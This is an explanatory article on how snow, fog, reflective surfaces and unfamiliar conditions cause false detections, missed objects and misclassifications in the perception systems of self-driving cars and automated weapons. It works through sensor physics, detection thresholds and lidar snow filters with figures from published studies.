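# Perception failures in autonomous vehicles and weapons caused by snow, fog, mirrors, birds and unfamiliar streets

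## How machines detect and identify objects, and the three ways they err

Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems and weapons with automated targeting use software to turn readings from cameras, lasers, radars or heat sensors into a list of objects, each with a position and a label. The machine brakes, steers or fires according to that list. A perception failure occurs when the list does not match the machine's surroundings. Ordinary things can cause one. Snowflakes reflect laser light back to the sensor, fog scatters it, and mirrors divert it. A gull can return a radar echo much like a small drone's, and a street in a new city may hold vehicles that never appeared in the software's training examples.

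A perception system can make three kinds of error. A false detection (false positive) is a reported object that does not exist. A missed object (false negative) is a real object that the system fails to report. A misclassification is a real object given the wrong label, such as a bird listed as a drone. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which describes a way to test driving software by planting artificial errors in it, groups wrong labels with invented objects. Keeping the three kinds separate is useful because a car can still brake for a pedestrian it has mislabeled, but not for one it has missed.

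### Who or what acts on the list

The harm an error causes depends heavily on whether a person supervises how the machine acts on its list of detected objects. In driver assistance, such as lane keeping or adaptive cruise control, a human driver supervises and must step in when needed. A driverless vehicle has no supervising driver. Its maker instead restricts it to an operational design domain, the roads and weather it was designed for.

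Military systems divide in a similar way. Decision-support targeting software sorts intelligence or proposes targets, and people decide whether to attack. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats sorting intelligence and proposing targets as separate jobs because each has its own difficulties. An autonomous weapon, by a widely used definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention (*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, 2019). Such a weapon need not be sophisticated, and most of those in service in 2019 followed simple fixed rules.

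Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe what happens when software mistakes a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something stops it. Decision-support software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, but people tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, which weakens this check. An analyst can reject a false target on the screen but is less likely to notice civilians the software missed, because the screen doesn't show them.

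Some machines belong to both military groups. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. Fifty advised an operator, and 49 could engage targets on their own. Another 31 advised operators, but it was unclear whether they could also engage targets on their own.

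### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It gives more detail than any other common sensor, and only a camera can detect the colour of a traffic light. But a single image doesn't record distance, so software has to estimate it from geometry.

Lidar measures distance directly by timing laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 400 nanoseconds has made a 120-metre round trip to a surface 60 metres away. Thousands of such measurements make a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one scan. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works in the dark.

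Radar does something similar with radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz in cars, and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Rain and fog affect it far less than they affect a camera or lidar, but its picture is coarse.

An infrared (thermal) camera records the heat radiation from objects. It works without a lamp or daylight, as long as the object and its background differ in temperature. Many weapons home in on these heat signatures. Lidars often use infrared light too, but they emit the light and time its return instead of recording the heat from objects.

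*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its catalogue of sensor faults with recordings from a car whose lidar has 128 beams and completes ten scans a second. The lidar separates directions 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.1 degrees apart vertically, so at 60 metres it records at most about forty points per scan on a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall. The car's radar can only separate directions at least 0.9 degrees apart, which at that distance is nearly a metre, wider than the person.

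### From signal to action

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The car will reach her in a little over four seconds, during which its lidar will complete about 43 scans.

Each scan starts as raw signal, with her forty points among up to 230,000 others. Errors can begin before any recognition software runs. Snowflakes clustered near the bumper return points of their own, which can cause a false detection. A dark coat may return too little light to register. The lidar's firmware filters out what looks like noise and can discard valid returns, an error that Possenti and colleagues include in their list of faults.

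Next, a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, detects objects by marking the regions that resemble them and giving each region a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards regions that score below a set threshold. If it discards the woman's region, she is a missed object, and if it keeps the snow cluster, that is a false detection.

Classification, often the work of the same network, attaches the label: pedestrian, cyclist, car, post. This is where misclassification enters.

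Tracking then links detections from one scan to the next and works out speed and direction. A tracker commonly waits for several matching detections before it confirms an object, and deletes an object after several absences. This helps filter out snowflakes that appear in only one scan, but it can also delay braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway tests in which experimenters made the car ahead briefly vanish from perception and return. When the gap exceeded 0.4 seconds, or four scans at ten a second, the controller treated the returning car as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. Outside simulation, a burst of spray could plausibly cause a gap that short.

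Prediction estimates where each object will go, and a wrong label causes harm at this stage because the estimate depends on the label. A pedestrian may stop or turn back, a cyclist will probably ride on, and a post stays put. If the software has labelled the woman as a post, it will predict that she won't move and that the lane will be empty.

In the last step, the car brakes, steers or carries on. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) grades errors by their effect on this step, scoring a persistent false detection by the speed the car needlessly loses and a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. On two public driving datasets, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. The exact share depends on those thresholds, but a raw count of errors clearly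 overstates the danger, because a missed car parked well away from the vehicle's path may require no braking.

Weapons traditionally use a shorter version of this chain. Target recognition software, in use since the 1970s, compares a sensor reading with a library of stored signatures. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the usual criteria: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. The software ignores any reading that does not match. If a civilian lorry has an outline close enough to a stored signature, the software misclassifies it and makes it a target in the same step.

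### The confidence threshold

Someone has to choose the score below which the system discards a detection. The table uses invented numbers to show how this choice would affect a detector facing 100 real objects.

| Threshold | Objects found | Missed objects | False detections | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 91 | 9 | 19 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84 | 16 | 6 | 84% | 93% |
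| 0.8 | 66 | 34 | 1 | 66% | 99% |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, which is 91 out of 110 at a threshold of 0.4. Raising the threshold removes false detections but adds missed objects, so the right setting depends on the use. A car with a low threshold may brake for objects that aren't there, with traffic close behind it, while a high threshold gives a smoother ride but makes the car miss more pedestrians. Designers of a ship's defences against incoming missiles tend to choose a low threshold because the system has only seconds to respond, whereas a weapon for use near civilians ought to have a high one.

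Average precision condenses the whole trade-off into one score from 0 to 100 percent. The evaluator moves the threshold through its full range, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. With the four rows above, a rough version multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that setting:

0.66 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.91

The imaginary detector scores about 91 percent. A perfect one would score 100, with every object found and none invented.

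The score counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the real object's box by a set amount, or if their centres lie close enough together. These thresholds vary between benchmarks. An object found in the wrong place can therefore count twice, as a missed object and as a false detection. A misclassified object can also count twice, because evaluators usually compute the score separately for each class. For example, a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian counts as one missed cyclist and one false pedestrian. The standard calculation does not account for whether an object was directly in the car's path.

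Bad weather can lower the scores of real objects and raise those of snow and clutter. This makes every row of the table worse, so changing the threshold cannot restore the fair-weather figures. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite the same pattern in military target recognition, which works reliably in good weather against a plain background but produces far more false detections when the weather worsens or the background is more cluttered.

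### Distribution shift

A test score also provides little information about performance in conditions the test left out. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. Everyday conditions can cause it. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, a 2023 paper by Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, notes that A2D2, a driving dataset from the carmaker Audi, contains only well-lit daylight scenes. A detector trained only on A2D2 would therefore face a distribution shift when used after dark.

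The shortage of data is worse for weapons. Developers need examples of each target against many backgrounds and in many kinds of weather, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that secrecy often keeps existing data from them. Conditions in the field can also differ from the training data culturally as well as visually. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) describes hypothetical software that looks for temporary command posts. If its training data lack local religious customs, it may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity.

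Confidence scores offer poor protection against these errors because a network can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A car that rarely fails overall can still be unpredictable the first time it drives in icy conditions. Developers may discover a gap in the training data only when a vehicle encounters the missing scene, often in an accident, according to *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026).

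### Where a failure starts

Failures can also be sorted by whether they originate in the air, on the sensor, at the object's surface, in the learned model or in the map. A single snowstorm can cause failures in all five places. Two catalogues together cover most of these origins. Possenti and colleagues sort faults by root cause into hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's own software, and combinations of these, but do not include the recognition model. Zendel and colleagues used a safety method from the chemical industry. Five experts traced the light from source to object to receiver and, at each place, combined a property with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "no". For example, "object, no, reflectance" describes a surface so dark that it returns no laser light and is invisible to lidar. The exercise produced 136 hazards for lidar, each with a counterpart for cameras.

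Rain, fog, snow, dust and spray in the air scatter or absorb a sensor's signal. To see whether cameras and lidars fail together, Zendel and colleagues ran hazard detectors over 41,000 A2D2 images and then checked the lidar data for the 3,455 that the detectors flagged. Particles in the air, many of them spray from cars on wet highways, affected 639 frames. The lidar data showed possible or clear degradation in 426 of those and strong degradation in 181. Overexposure was far more common, at 2,691 frames, but the lidar data was degraded in only 228 of them, and strongly in four. Many of the overexposed frames merely contained bright sky, so the comparison is loose. The results still suggest that airborne water often impairs both sensors, while too much light mostly affects only the camera.

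Mud, ice and condensation block a sensor's window, lasers weaken with age, and vibration knocks instruments out of alignment. Slow misalignment is especially hard to notice, because each sensor still appears to work normally while the sensors' measurements diverge. One fault can also lead to another, as when a cracked lens lets in moisture that later condenses.

An object's surface material determines how much of a lidar's light returns and from where. Zendel and colleagues placed test objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar in a dark room. The measured distance to a glass pitcher was off by 1.7 metres on average, largely because the lidar had measured the wall behind it. An empty acrylic stand returned 5 percent of the expected points, but it returned all of them with a sheet of paper inside. Matt black paint also returned all the expected points and shifted the measured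 distance by only about two centimetres.

When fog or glass causes a wrong lidar reading, the lidar is still working as its maker intended. Carmakers have separate safety standards for malfunctions, such as a failing laser (ISO 26262), and for the limits of equipment that works as designed (ISO 21448).

Errors **in the learned model** occur when it receives good data but gives a wrong answer, typically because such scenes were rare or absent in its training data. Software that checks sensor health does not detect these errors.

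**Errors in the map** exist before the journey starts. Some vehicles compare their sensor readings with a stored map to work out where they are and where the lanes run. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that military ground vehicles relied so heavily on such maps that most could navigate alone only in places that had been mapped beforehand and had changed little since. If a road crew moves a lane overnight, a vehicle may follow the old layout even when its camera, lidar and model all work correctly.

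## How fog hides objects and creates false ones

Fog is made of water droplets up to about 0.04 millimetres across, suspended in the air near the ground. The droplets absorb little light but scatter it in all directions. This scattering weakens a lidar's beam on its way to an object and back (attenuation), so distant objects fade from the point cloud. It also sends some light straight back to the sensor (backscatter), and the sensor can register this light as an echo from a solid surface and record a point in empty air.

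### How much light survives

In uniform fog, every metre of air removes the same fraction of the remaining light. After R metres, the fraction left is exp(−αR), where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient. Lidar light must travel to an object R metres away and back, so the fraction left is exp(−2αR).

Weather services report visibility instead of α. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) gives the standard conversion. Visibility, V, is the distance light travels before only 5 percent of it remains. Solving exp(−αV) = 0.05 gives αV = ln 20 ≈ 3, so α is about 3/V. Conditions are officially classed as fog when V is below one kilometre.

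With 50 metres of visibility, α is 0.06 per metre, and the surviving shares are:

| Distance to object | One way (camera) | Out and back (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The share of lidar light that gets through the fog is the square of the camera's share, because lidar light travels to the object and back, while the daylight a camera records crosses the fog between object and lens only once. Lidar echoes also weaken with the square of the distance, even in clear air. In this fog, an object's echo is therefore about 230 times weaker at 50 metres than at 20 metres, compared with about six times weaker without fog.

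### False points close to the sensor

*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner et al., 2021) models the returning lidar signal as the sum of a sharp peak at the distance of a solid object and a broad hump from fog droplets, which send light back all along the beam. The hump is highest within the first few metres, where the beam is still strong and the returning light has little distance to cover.

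A lidar that reports one distance per pulse usually picks the strongest peak in the returning light. Fog produces a peak of about the same height in every direction, but an object's peak shrinks as the object gets farther away or the fog thickens. In one of the paper's examples, the peak from an object 30 metres away is higher than the fog's peak in thin fog and lower in thick fog. When the fog's peak is higher, the lidar misses the object and records a false point near the car.

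In a real recording from one foggy road, Hahner and colleagues found a half-circle of false points on the right, where there was open space behind a guardrail. They found almost none on the left, where a hillside was close enough to return a stronger echo than the fog.

The visibility at which false points appear also depends on the lidar. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* compares three models outdoors. One began to report points in empty air when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, which is still too clear to count as fog, and another did so below 800 metres. The third reported almost none at any visibility in the test.

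If enough false lidar points fall close together, detection software can classify them as an object. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) found that, in a simulation of dense fog, a lidar detector reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the car.

### Lidar range in a fog chamber and on a test track

*A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) reports the best-known measurements of lidar range in fog, made in 2018. The researchers tested four car lidars in a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that can hold fog at a chosen density. A person moved half-metre-square panels along the chamber to find the farthest point at which each lidar still detected them. When visibility fell below 40 metres, none of the four could detect a panel 25 metres away, even one that reflected 90 percent of the light.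 In clear air, two of these models can detect a similarly reflective target at 120 metres. The panels were wet and faced the sensors squarely, which probably made them easier to detect than most objects on a road.

Newer lidars have better detectors, but exponential loss limits how much they help. Suppose a lidar can only just detect an object at 25 metres when visibility is 50 metres. By the formula above, ten times the laser power, or a detector ten times as sensitive, would extend its range to about 37 metres. In clear air, the same improvement would more than triple the range.

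Eye safety also limits the power of lidar pulses. Most car lidars use a wavelength of about 905 nanometres, which the eye focuses onto the retina, and they already work close to the limit for class 1, the safest category of laser. At 1,550 nanometres, the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina, so the pulses can be stronger. But the lasers and detectors cost more, and the longer wavelength does not penetrate fog much better. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory work in which fog with visibility below 500 metres weakened light by nearly the same amount at all wavelengths between 600 and 1,500 nanometres. A stronger pulse also brightens the echoes from the fog and the object in the same proportion.

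One of the lidars in the chamber could adjust its own power, but in fog its average power level was only five out of seven. Bijelic and colleagues suspect that bright echoes from nearby droplets caused its software to treat the signal as strong enough.

*Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that tested detection software as well as the sensor. A car with two roof-mounted lidars approached a stationary car on a closed track in heavy fog. The software first detected the stationary car at 27 to 47 metres, depending on the run. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 27 metres in about two seconds. In some cases the software missed the stationary car altogether or reported an object where there was only a cluster of reflections from the fog. It gave no warning of either error, and its confidence scores looked normal. The experiment covered only six scenarios with one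 target car, so these distances are not general limits.

### How cameras lose contrast

Fog changes a camera image by weakening the light from each object and adding a glow of scattered daylight. The usual formula, Koschmieder's law, is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the glow, and t is the one-way share from the table above. Droplets scatter all visible colours about equally, so the glow is white or grey.

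Suppose a dark car has a brightness of 20 and the road behind it 80, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the fog's glow is 85. With 50 metres of visibility, the car and road would appear at about 65 and 83 from 20 metres away, and at 82 and 85 from 50 metres. The difference between them would shrink from 60 to 3, which is easy to lose in image noise. Cameras on military drones and Teslas lose contrast in the same way. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in fog and glare.

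*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) measured how this affects detection by simulating the same driving scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. It compared a detector trained on clear images, the same detector with software that first removed haze from the images, and detectors trained on foggy images. The table gives average precision for vehicles. The haze-removal figures are for a simple contrast-boosting method from 2009.

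| Visibility | Trained on clear images | With haze removal | Trained on fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 69.2% | – | – |
| 165 m | 56.1% | 62.7% | 69.3% |
| 100 m | 45.9% | 55.7% | 71.6% |
| 50 m | 27.2% | 43.8% | 64.7% |

Most of the drop in score came from missed objects. At 50 metres of visibility, the detector trained on clear images found 25 percent of the vehicles, down from 62 percent in clear air, while its precision fell only from 81 to 69 percent.

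Training the detector on foggy images recovered nearly all the lost performance. This suggests that the main problem was distribution shift, since the faint outlines were still in the images but the detector had not learned to use them. Haze removal helped less. A neural network that produced much more faithful images than the 2009 method gave no better detection, probably because a detector depends more on strong edges than on accurate colours.

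Simulated fog is an easier test than real fog, though, because the same formula generates the training fog and the test fog. Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on simulated fog, then on real foggy photographs, and tested it on other real ones. At best, it scored 1.2 percentage points higher than a detector trained only on the real photographs. With the default training settings, it scored lower.

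Lidar detectors have a harder limit because training cannot restore points that the sensor never recorded. Hahner and colleagues tested five detectors on real roads. The one that detected cars best in clear weather scored 77 percent there and 46 percent in dense fog. Adding simulated fog to its training raised its dense-fog score to 47 percent. The other four gained between 1 and 5 points.

### Why radar passes through, and what that costs

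Fog droplets scatter 77-gigahertz automotive radar very little because its wavelength, about 4 millimetres, is roughly a hundred times the width of the largest droplets. They scatter lidar strongly because its wavelengths are similar to the width of the smallest droplets or shorter. Panwar and colleagues considered fog's effect on radar so small that they left it out of their simulation.

Radar's long wavelength also makes its picture coarse. For an antenna of a given width, longer waves produce a wider beam, so a radar small enough to fit behind a bumper cannot separate objects that lie in nearly the same direction. At 100 metres, two cars side by side can merge into one reading that contains little information about shape.

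*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) compared the sensors on real roads. Its dataset, presented in 2020, comes from 10,000 kilometres of driving in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. It became a standard test for fog, and the Hahner experiments used it. Although the route was chosen for bad weather, the dataset contains only about 1,000 labelled frames in dense fog, which the researchers defined as visibility below 100 metres.

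The researchers trained the same type of network separately on each sensor's clear-weather data and then tested it in fog. Between clear air and dense fog, the lidar network's average precision for cars fell from 57 to 25 percent, while the radar network's rose from 9 to 14 percent and the camera network's from 76 to 78 percent. The radar and camera scores rose because the foggy scenes were simpler, with fewer cars partly hidden behind others, not because fog improves either sensor. The drop in the lidar score therefore probably understates the harm from fog. Radar scored poorly in all weather, partly because of its coarse resolution and the tested unit's limit of 100 points per scan.

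The steady camera score is hard to reconcile with the collapse in FogDrive. The simulation used identical scenes at every density, which isolates the effect of fog, but it generated the fog with a formula. The road data contain real fog, but the traffic changed with the weather, and many "dense" frames may have had visibility closer to 100 metres than to 50. Neither result establishes how much worse a camera performs in natural fog.

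### Separating the fog's echo from the object's

A lidar can sometimes tell fog from a solid object because their echoes arrive at different times and have different shapes. For example, if a patch of fog is 5 metres ahead and a car is behind it at 15 metres, the fog's echo arrives first.

1. The laser fires a pulse lasting about 10 nanoseconds. The detector then counts returning light in steps of one nanosecond, each equal to 15 centimetres of distance. The full record of these counts is the waveform.
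2. After about 33 nanoseconds, light returns from the fog. The droplets lie at many different distances, so the count rises and falls gradually, as a broad hump.
3. After 100 nanoseconds, the car's echo arrives. It is narrower, because the light comes from a single surface, and weaker than usual, because it has crossed the fog twice.
4. The processor subtracts the steady background of daylight and looks for peaks above a threshold.
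5. A single-echo lidar reports the strongest peak, which may be the fog. A multi-echo lidar reports two or three peaks, and the software can choose the last, since light rarely returns from behind a solid car.

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) traces the use of waveforms in fog and smoke to work from 2014. Commercial multi-echo lidars followed, but the extra echoes help only slightly. In the Clermont-Ferrand chamber, the last echoes were closer to the clear-air scan than the strongest echoes, but extra echoes and adjusted noise thresholds together added only a few metres of range. Hahner and colleagues kept only the points where the strongest and last echoes matched, which raised car detection scores in dense fog by less than one percentage point.

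Multi-echo processing fails when the car's echo is too weak to pass the threshold or to rank among the few peaks the lidar reports. Lidars normally discard the waveform after finding the peaks, so it can't be searched again for the missed echo. Discarding it saves storage, bandwidth and time, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026).

A full-waveform lidar records the entire returning light signal. One way to process this waveform is to treat it as several overlapping pulses plus constant background noise and calculate each pulse's height and position. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) warns that this takes a lot of computing and can delay the point cloud, and that in heavy rain or fog the false returns can form curtains too dense to remove.

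Scheuble, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Lidar Waveforms are Worth 40x128x33 Words*, trained a neural network to process neighbouring waveforms together. A faint bump in one waveform could be noise, but similar bumps at the same distance in many neighbouring waveforms probably come from a surface. In real fog, the network recovered 74 percent of the true points, compared with 37 percent for conventional peak-finding. For weakly reflecting targets, the distance at which half the points could still be recovered rose from 29 to 57 metres. These are large gains, but the real fog data behind them consisted of 13 frames.

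Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) give that count in *Fog-FWL*, and have since built a much larger dataset of 7,527 real full-waveform frames. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in an outdoor car park and used a fog machine to put patches of fog between the lidar and the vehicles. Before each fog release, they made a recording to show where every laser beam should meet a surface. They then graded the foggy recordings by how much of the original height of the vehicles' signal peaks remained.

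In the easiest group, where at least 70 percent survived, the object's echo was among the three strongest peaks for 87 percent of the beams aimed at vehicles. That fell to 66 percent in the middle group and 35 percent in the hardest, where less than 40 percent survived. The object's echo was the strongest peak for only 12 percent of beams in the hardest group. A lidar that reports three echoes would therefore lose about two-thirds of the vehicle's surface in that group, and one that reports a single echo would lose almost nine-tenths.

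Full-waveform processing may not recover all of the missing echoes. Ikeda and colleagues marked the object's position from the fog-free recording even where the foggy waveform had no peak there, so some echoes may be too weak for any method to find. The detector also counts single photons, and after each one the sensing element cannot register another for a few nanoseconds, so light from fog just in front of a car can make it miss some of the car's echo.

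The dataset's fog is artificial and its vehicles are close. In uniform fog with 100 metres of visibility, roughly 40 percent of the signal from a car 15 metres away would survive, but only 5 percent from a car at 50 metres, a distance the recordings do not cover. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published results for any recovery method on the dataset, so nobody knows how many of the lost echoes software can recover.

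## How snow affects sensors, roads and the shapes of objects

Falling snow causes backscatter and attenuation in a lidar, much as fog does, but snow also settles. It sticks to the sensors, buries lane markings and kerbs, narrows the road, and changes the look and shape of cars and people. These problems need different remedies. For example, software can delete the lidar points that falling flakes produce, but it can't clear an iced-over sensor window or uncover a lane marking.

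### Falling flakes

A snowflake is usually narrower than a laser beam but large enough for a lidar to record it as a point. *DSOR* (Kurup and Bos, 2021) shows a scan from Hancock, Michigan, taken while snow fell at 1.5 centimetres an hour. Points from the flakes hid two oncoming vehicles, and a program that groups nearby points into objects missed both.

The scan comes from the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), which Kurup and Bos recorded in a part of Michigan that gets about five metres of snow a year. They labelled 3.6 billion lidar points, distinguishing falling snow from snow that had built up beside the road. Most research on removing snow from lidar data relies on WADS, because few other datasets mark individual flakes.

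Most false points from snow appear close to the sensor, because a snowflake is so small that it returns enough light only at short range. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, fitted a curve to the distances of false points in simulated rain and snow. The curve puts the average false point about 5 metres away and roughly nine in ten within 10 metres. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, estimated that snowflakes produced between 0.7 and 28 percent of the points in their WADS scans, with an average of 9 percent.

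Cameras record nearby flakes as pale blobs or streaks that cover parts of the scene. Snow affects radar less. Flakes can be wider than the radar's 4-millimetre wavelength, but dry snow reflects radio waves weakly. Wet snow weakens the signal more than dry snow does.

### Snow and ice on the sensor

A falling snowflake blocks a lidar beam for one scan, but snow stuck to the sensor's window blocks the same directions in every scan, so the tracker can't fill the gap by waiting for the next one. Most of the resulting errors are missed objects. Meltwater on a camera lens bends light and blurs the image, and slush on a bumper can absorb the signal from the radar behind it.

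The usual remedy is to heat and wash the sensors. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, has fitted its cars with an automatic cleaning system that includes heating elements. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the system keeps the sensors clear enough for a car to keep driving. The company does not give the rate of icing that the system can handle.

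### Snow on the road

Snow hides the painted lines and kerbs that a camera uses to find the lane. Human drivers then tend to follow the tyre tracks of earlier cars, which may not match the painted lanes. Ploughs push snow to the sides, where it narrows the road and can cover parked cars up to their windows.

Snowbanks also cause trouble for vehicles that rely on a stored map, because they hide kerbs and add surfaces that aren't on the map. Kurup and Bos note that roadside snow can change enough within a day to confuse software that matches roadside features to the map, so even a map made that morning may be out of date.

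Snow also makes late detections more dangerous. Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, which interviews the University of Toronto researcher Steven Waslander, points out that slippery roads leave much less time to correct a mistake. With typical friction values, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop on dry tarmac, about 40 on packed snow and nearly 100 on ice. In the fog experiment Lee described, the software first detected a stationary car at 27 to 47 metres, which is far enough to stop on a dry road but often too close on packed snow.

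### Filtering by the spacing of points

A snow filter checks each lidar scan before the detector receives it and deletes the points that resemble flakes. Flakes are scattered through the air, so a point from a flake usually has few close neighbours, while a point on a wall or car has many. The filter that Kurup and Bos designed, called DSOR, relies on this difference:

1. For each point, the filter finds a set number of nearest neighbours and averages the distances to them.
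2. It calculates the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of these averages over the whole scan, and sets a general limit, T = μ + sσ. The engineer chooses the constant s.
3. It then gives every point its own limit, T × r × d, where d is the point's distance from the lidar and r is a second constant.
4. It keeps the point if the average distance to its neighbours is below that limit, and deletes it otherwise.

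The limit has to grow with range because laser beams spread out. The WADS lidar's beams are about half a degree apart vertically, so neighbouring rows of points on a wall are 9 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 45 centimetres apart at 50 metres. A fixed limit strict enough to remove nearby flakes could also delete a distant wall.

Suppose T is 0.5 metres and r is 0.05 per metre. The limit is 12.5 centimetres for a point 5 metres away and 1 metre for a point 40 metres away. The filter deletes a snowflake 5 metres away if its neighbours average 30 centimetres away from it, but keeps a point with the same spacing on a car at 40 metres. A power line at 40 metres may return only a few points, spaced 1.5 metres apart on average, and the filter also deletes those.

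Kurup and Bos found this kind of loss in their results. Beyond 20 metres, DSOR removed treetops, poles and overhead power lines. It removed 95.6 percent of the snow points (its recall), but only 65.1 percent of the points it removed were snow (its precision).

By those figures, DSOR would delete roughly 9,600 snow points and 5,100 real ones from a scan of 200,000 points that includes 10,000 from snow. The deleted real points make up less than 3 percent of the scene, but they come disproportionately from thin and distant objects that had few points to begin with.

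Yan and Bengtsson added simulated heavy rain to a scan of a Swedish railway crossing and ran the same filter on it. The filter kept a vehicle and three pedestrians, but it removed the signal towers on both sides of the track and much of the detail in the rails.

### Filtering by the strength of the return

Other filters use intensity, the strength of each returning pulse. A flake usually sends back little light because it fills only part of the beam. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025), a paper on estimating a vehicle's movement from successive scans, found that most snow points in WADS had intensities between 0 and 2, while the strongest returns can reach 255. Deleting every point below 1 percent of the strongest return's intensity removed most of the flakes and left a few scattered ones.

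A real object can return as little light as a snowflake if it is dark, far away or at a steep angle to the beam. A simple filter that removes weak returns could therefore delete points from a black coat or the side of a distant car. It can also miss flakes very close to the sensor, because they sometimes return strong echoes.

An intensity filter called LIOR restores weak points that have close neighbours. This should preserve a dark car, whose points lie close together. But Kurup and Bos warn that flakes in heavy snow are also close together, so the filter may restore them as if they were an object.

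The best intensity limit also depends on the lidar's wavelength and power. Park and Shim (2026), in *LIORNet*, ran filters with unchanged settings on snowy scans from South Korea, Sweden and Denmark. LIOR left much of the snow in place. DROR, which counts each point's neighbours within a radius that grows with range, deleted most of the real points because its radius did not suit the new lidars.

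### Combining the two clues

Yan and Bengtsson's filter, IDSOR, uses spacing and intensity together. A point's limit is

s·T·(1 − α·h)

where T is the general limit from before and s is a constant. The value h is close to 1 for a weak return and close to 0 for a strong one. The value α is higher at distances where snow points are common, so intensity counts for more there.

Suppose s·T is 0.5 metres. Near the car, where α might be 0.8, a very weak return would need neighbours within about 11 centimetres on average, while the limit for a fairly strong one (h = 0.3) would be 38 centimetres. Farther out, where α might be 0.05, the limit would be 48 centimetres even for the very weak return. The filter is therefore stricter with weak points near the car than with those far away, which are more likely to belong to real objects.

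The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for several filters that three research groups tested on WADS. LIORNet, Park and Shim's own filter, is a neural network trained on labels generated automatically from intensity, reflectivity, edges and spacing.

| Filter | Clue | Kurup and Bos | Yan and Bengtsson | Park and Shim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | Spacing | 72 / 92 | 87 / 87 | 76 / 75 |
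| DSOR | Spacing | 65 / 96 | 83 / 93 | – |
| LIOR | Intensity, then spacing | – | – | 83 / 91 |
| DDIOR | Both | – | 47 / 97 | – |
| IDSOR | Both | – | 91 / 93 | – |
| LIORNet | Learned | – | – | 67 / 92 |

Each of the three groups favoured its own filter. They all used recordings from the same dataset, but DROR's precision ranges from 72 to 87 percent and its recall from 75 to 92 percent. A filter's score evidently depends a lot on which scans the researchers choose and how they set the constants. Yan and Bengtsson tuned every filter except DDIOR, for which they kept the published settings, which may partly explain its very low precision. They also took their scores from a single sequence.

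If a lidar completes ten scans a second, a snow filter must process each scan within 100 milliseconds to keep up. On a laptop processor, DSOR needed about 370 milliseconds and DROR about 510, while LIORNet needed 23.

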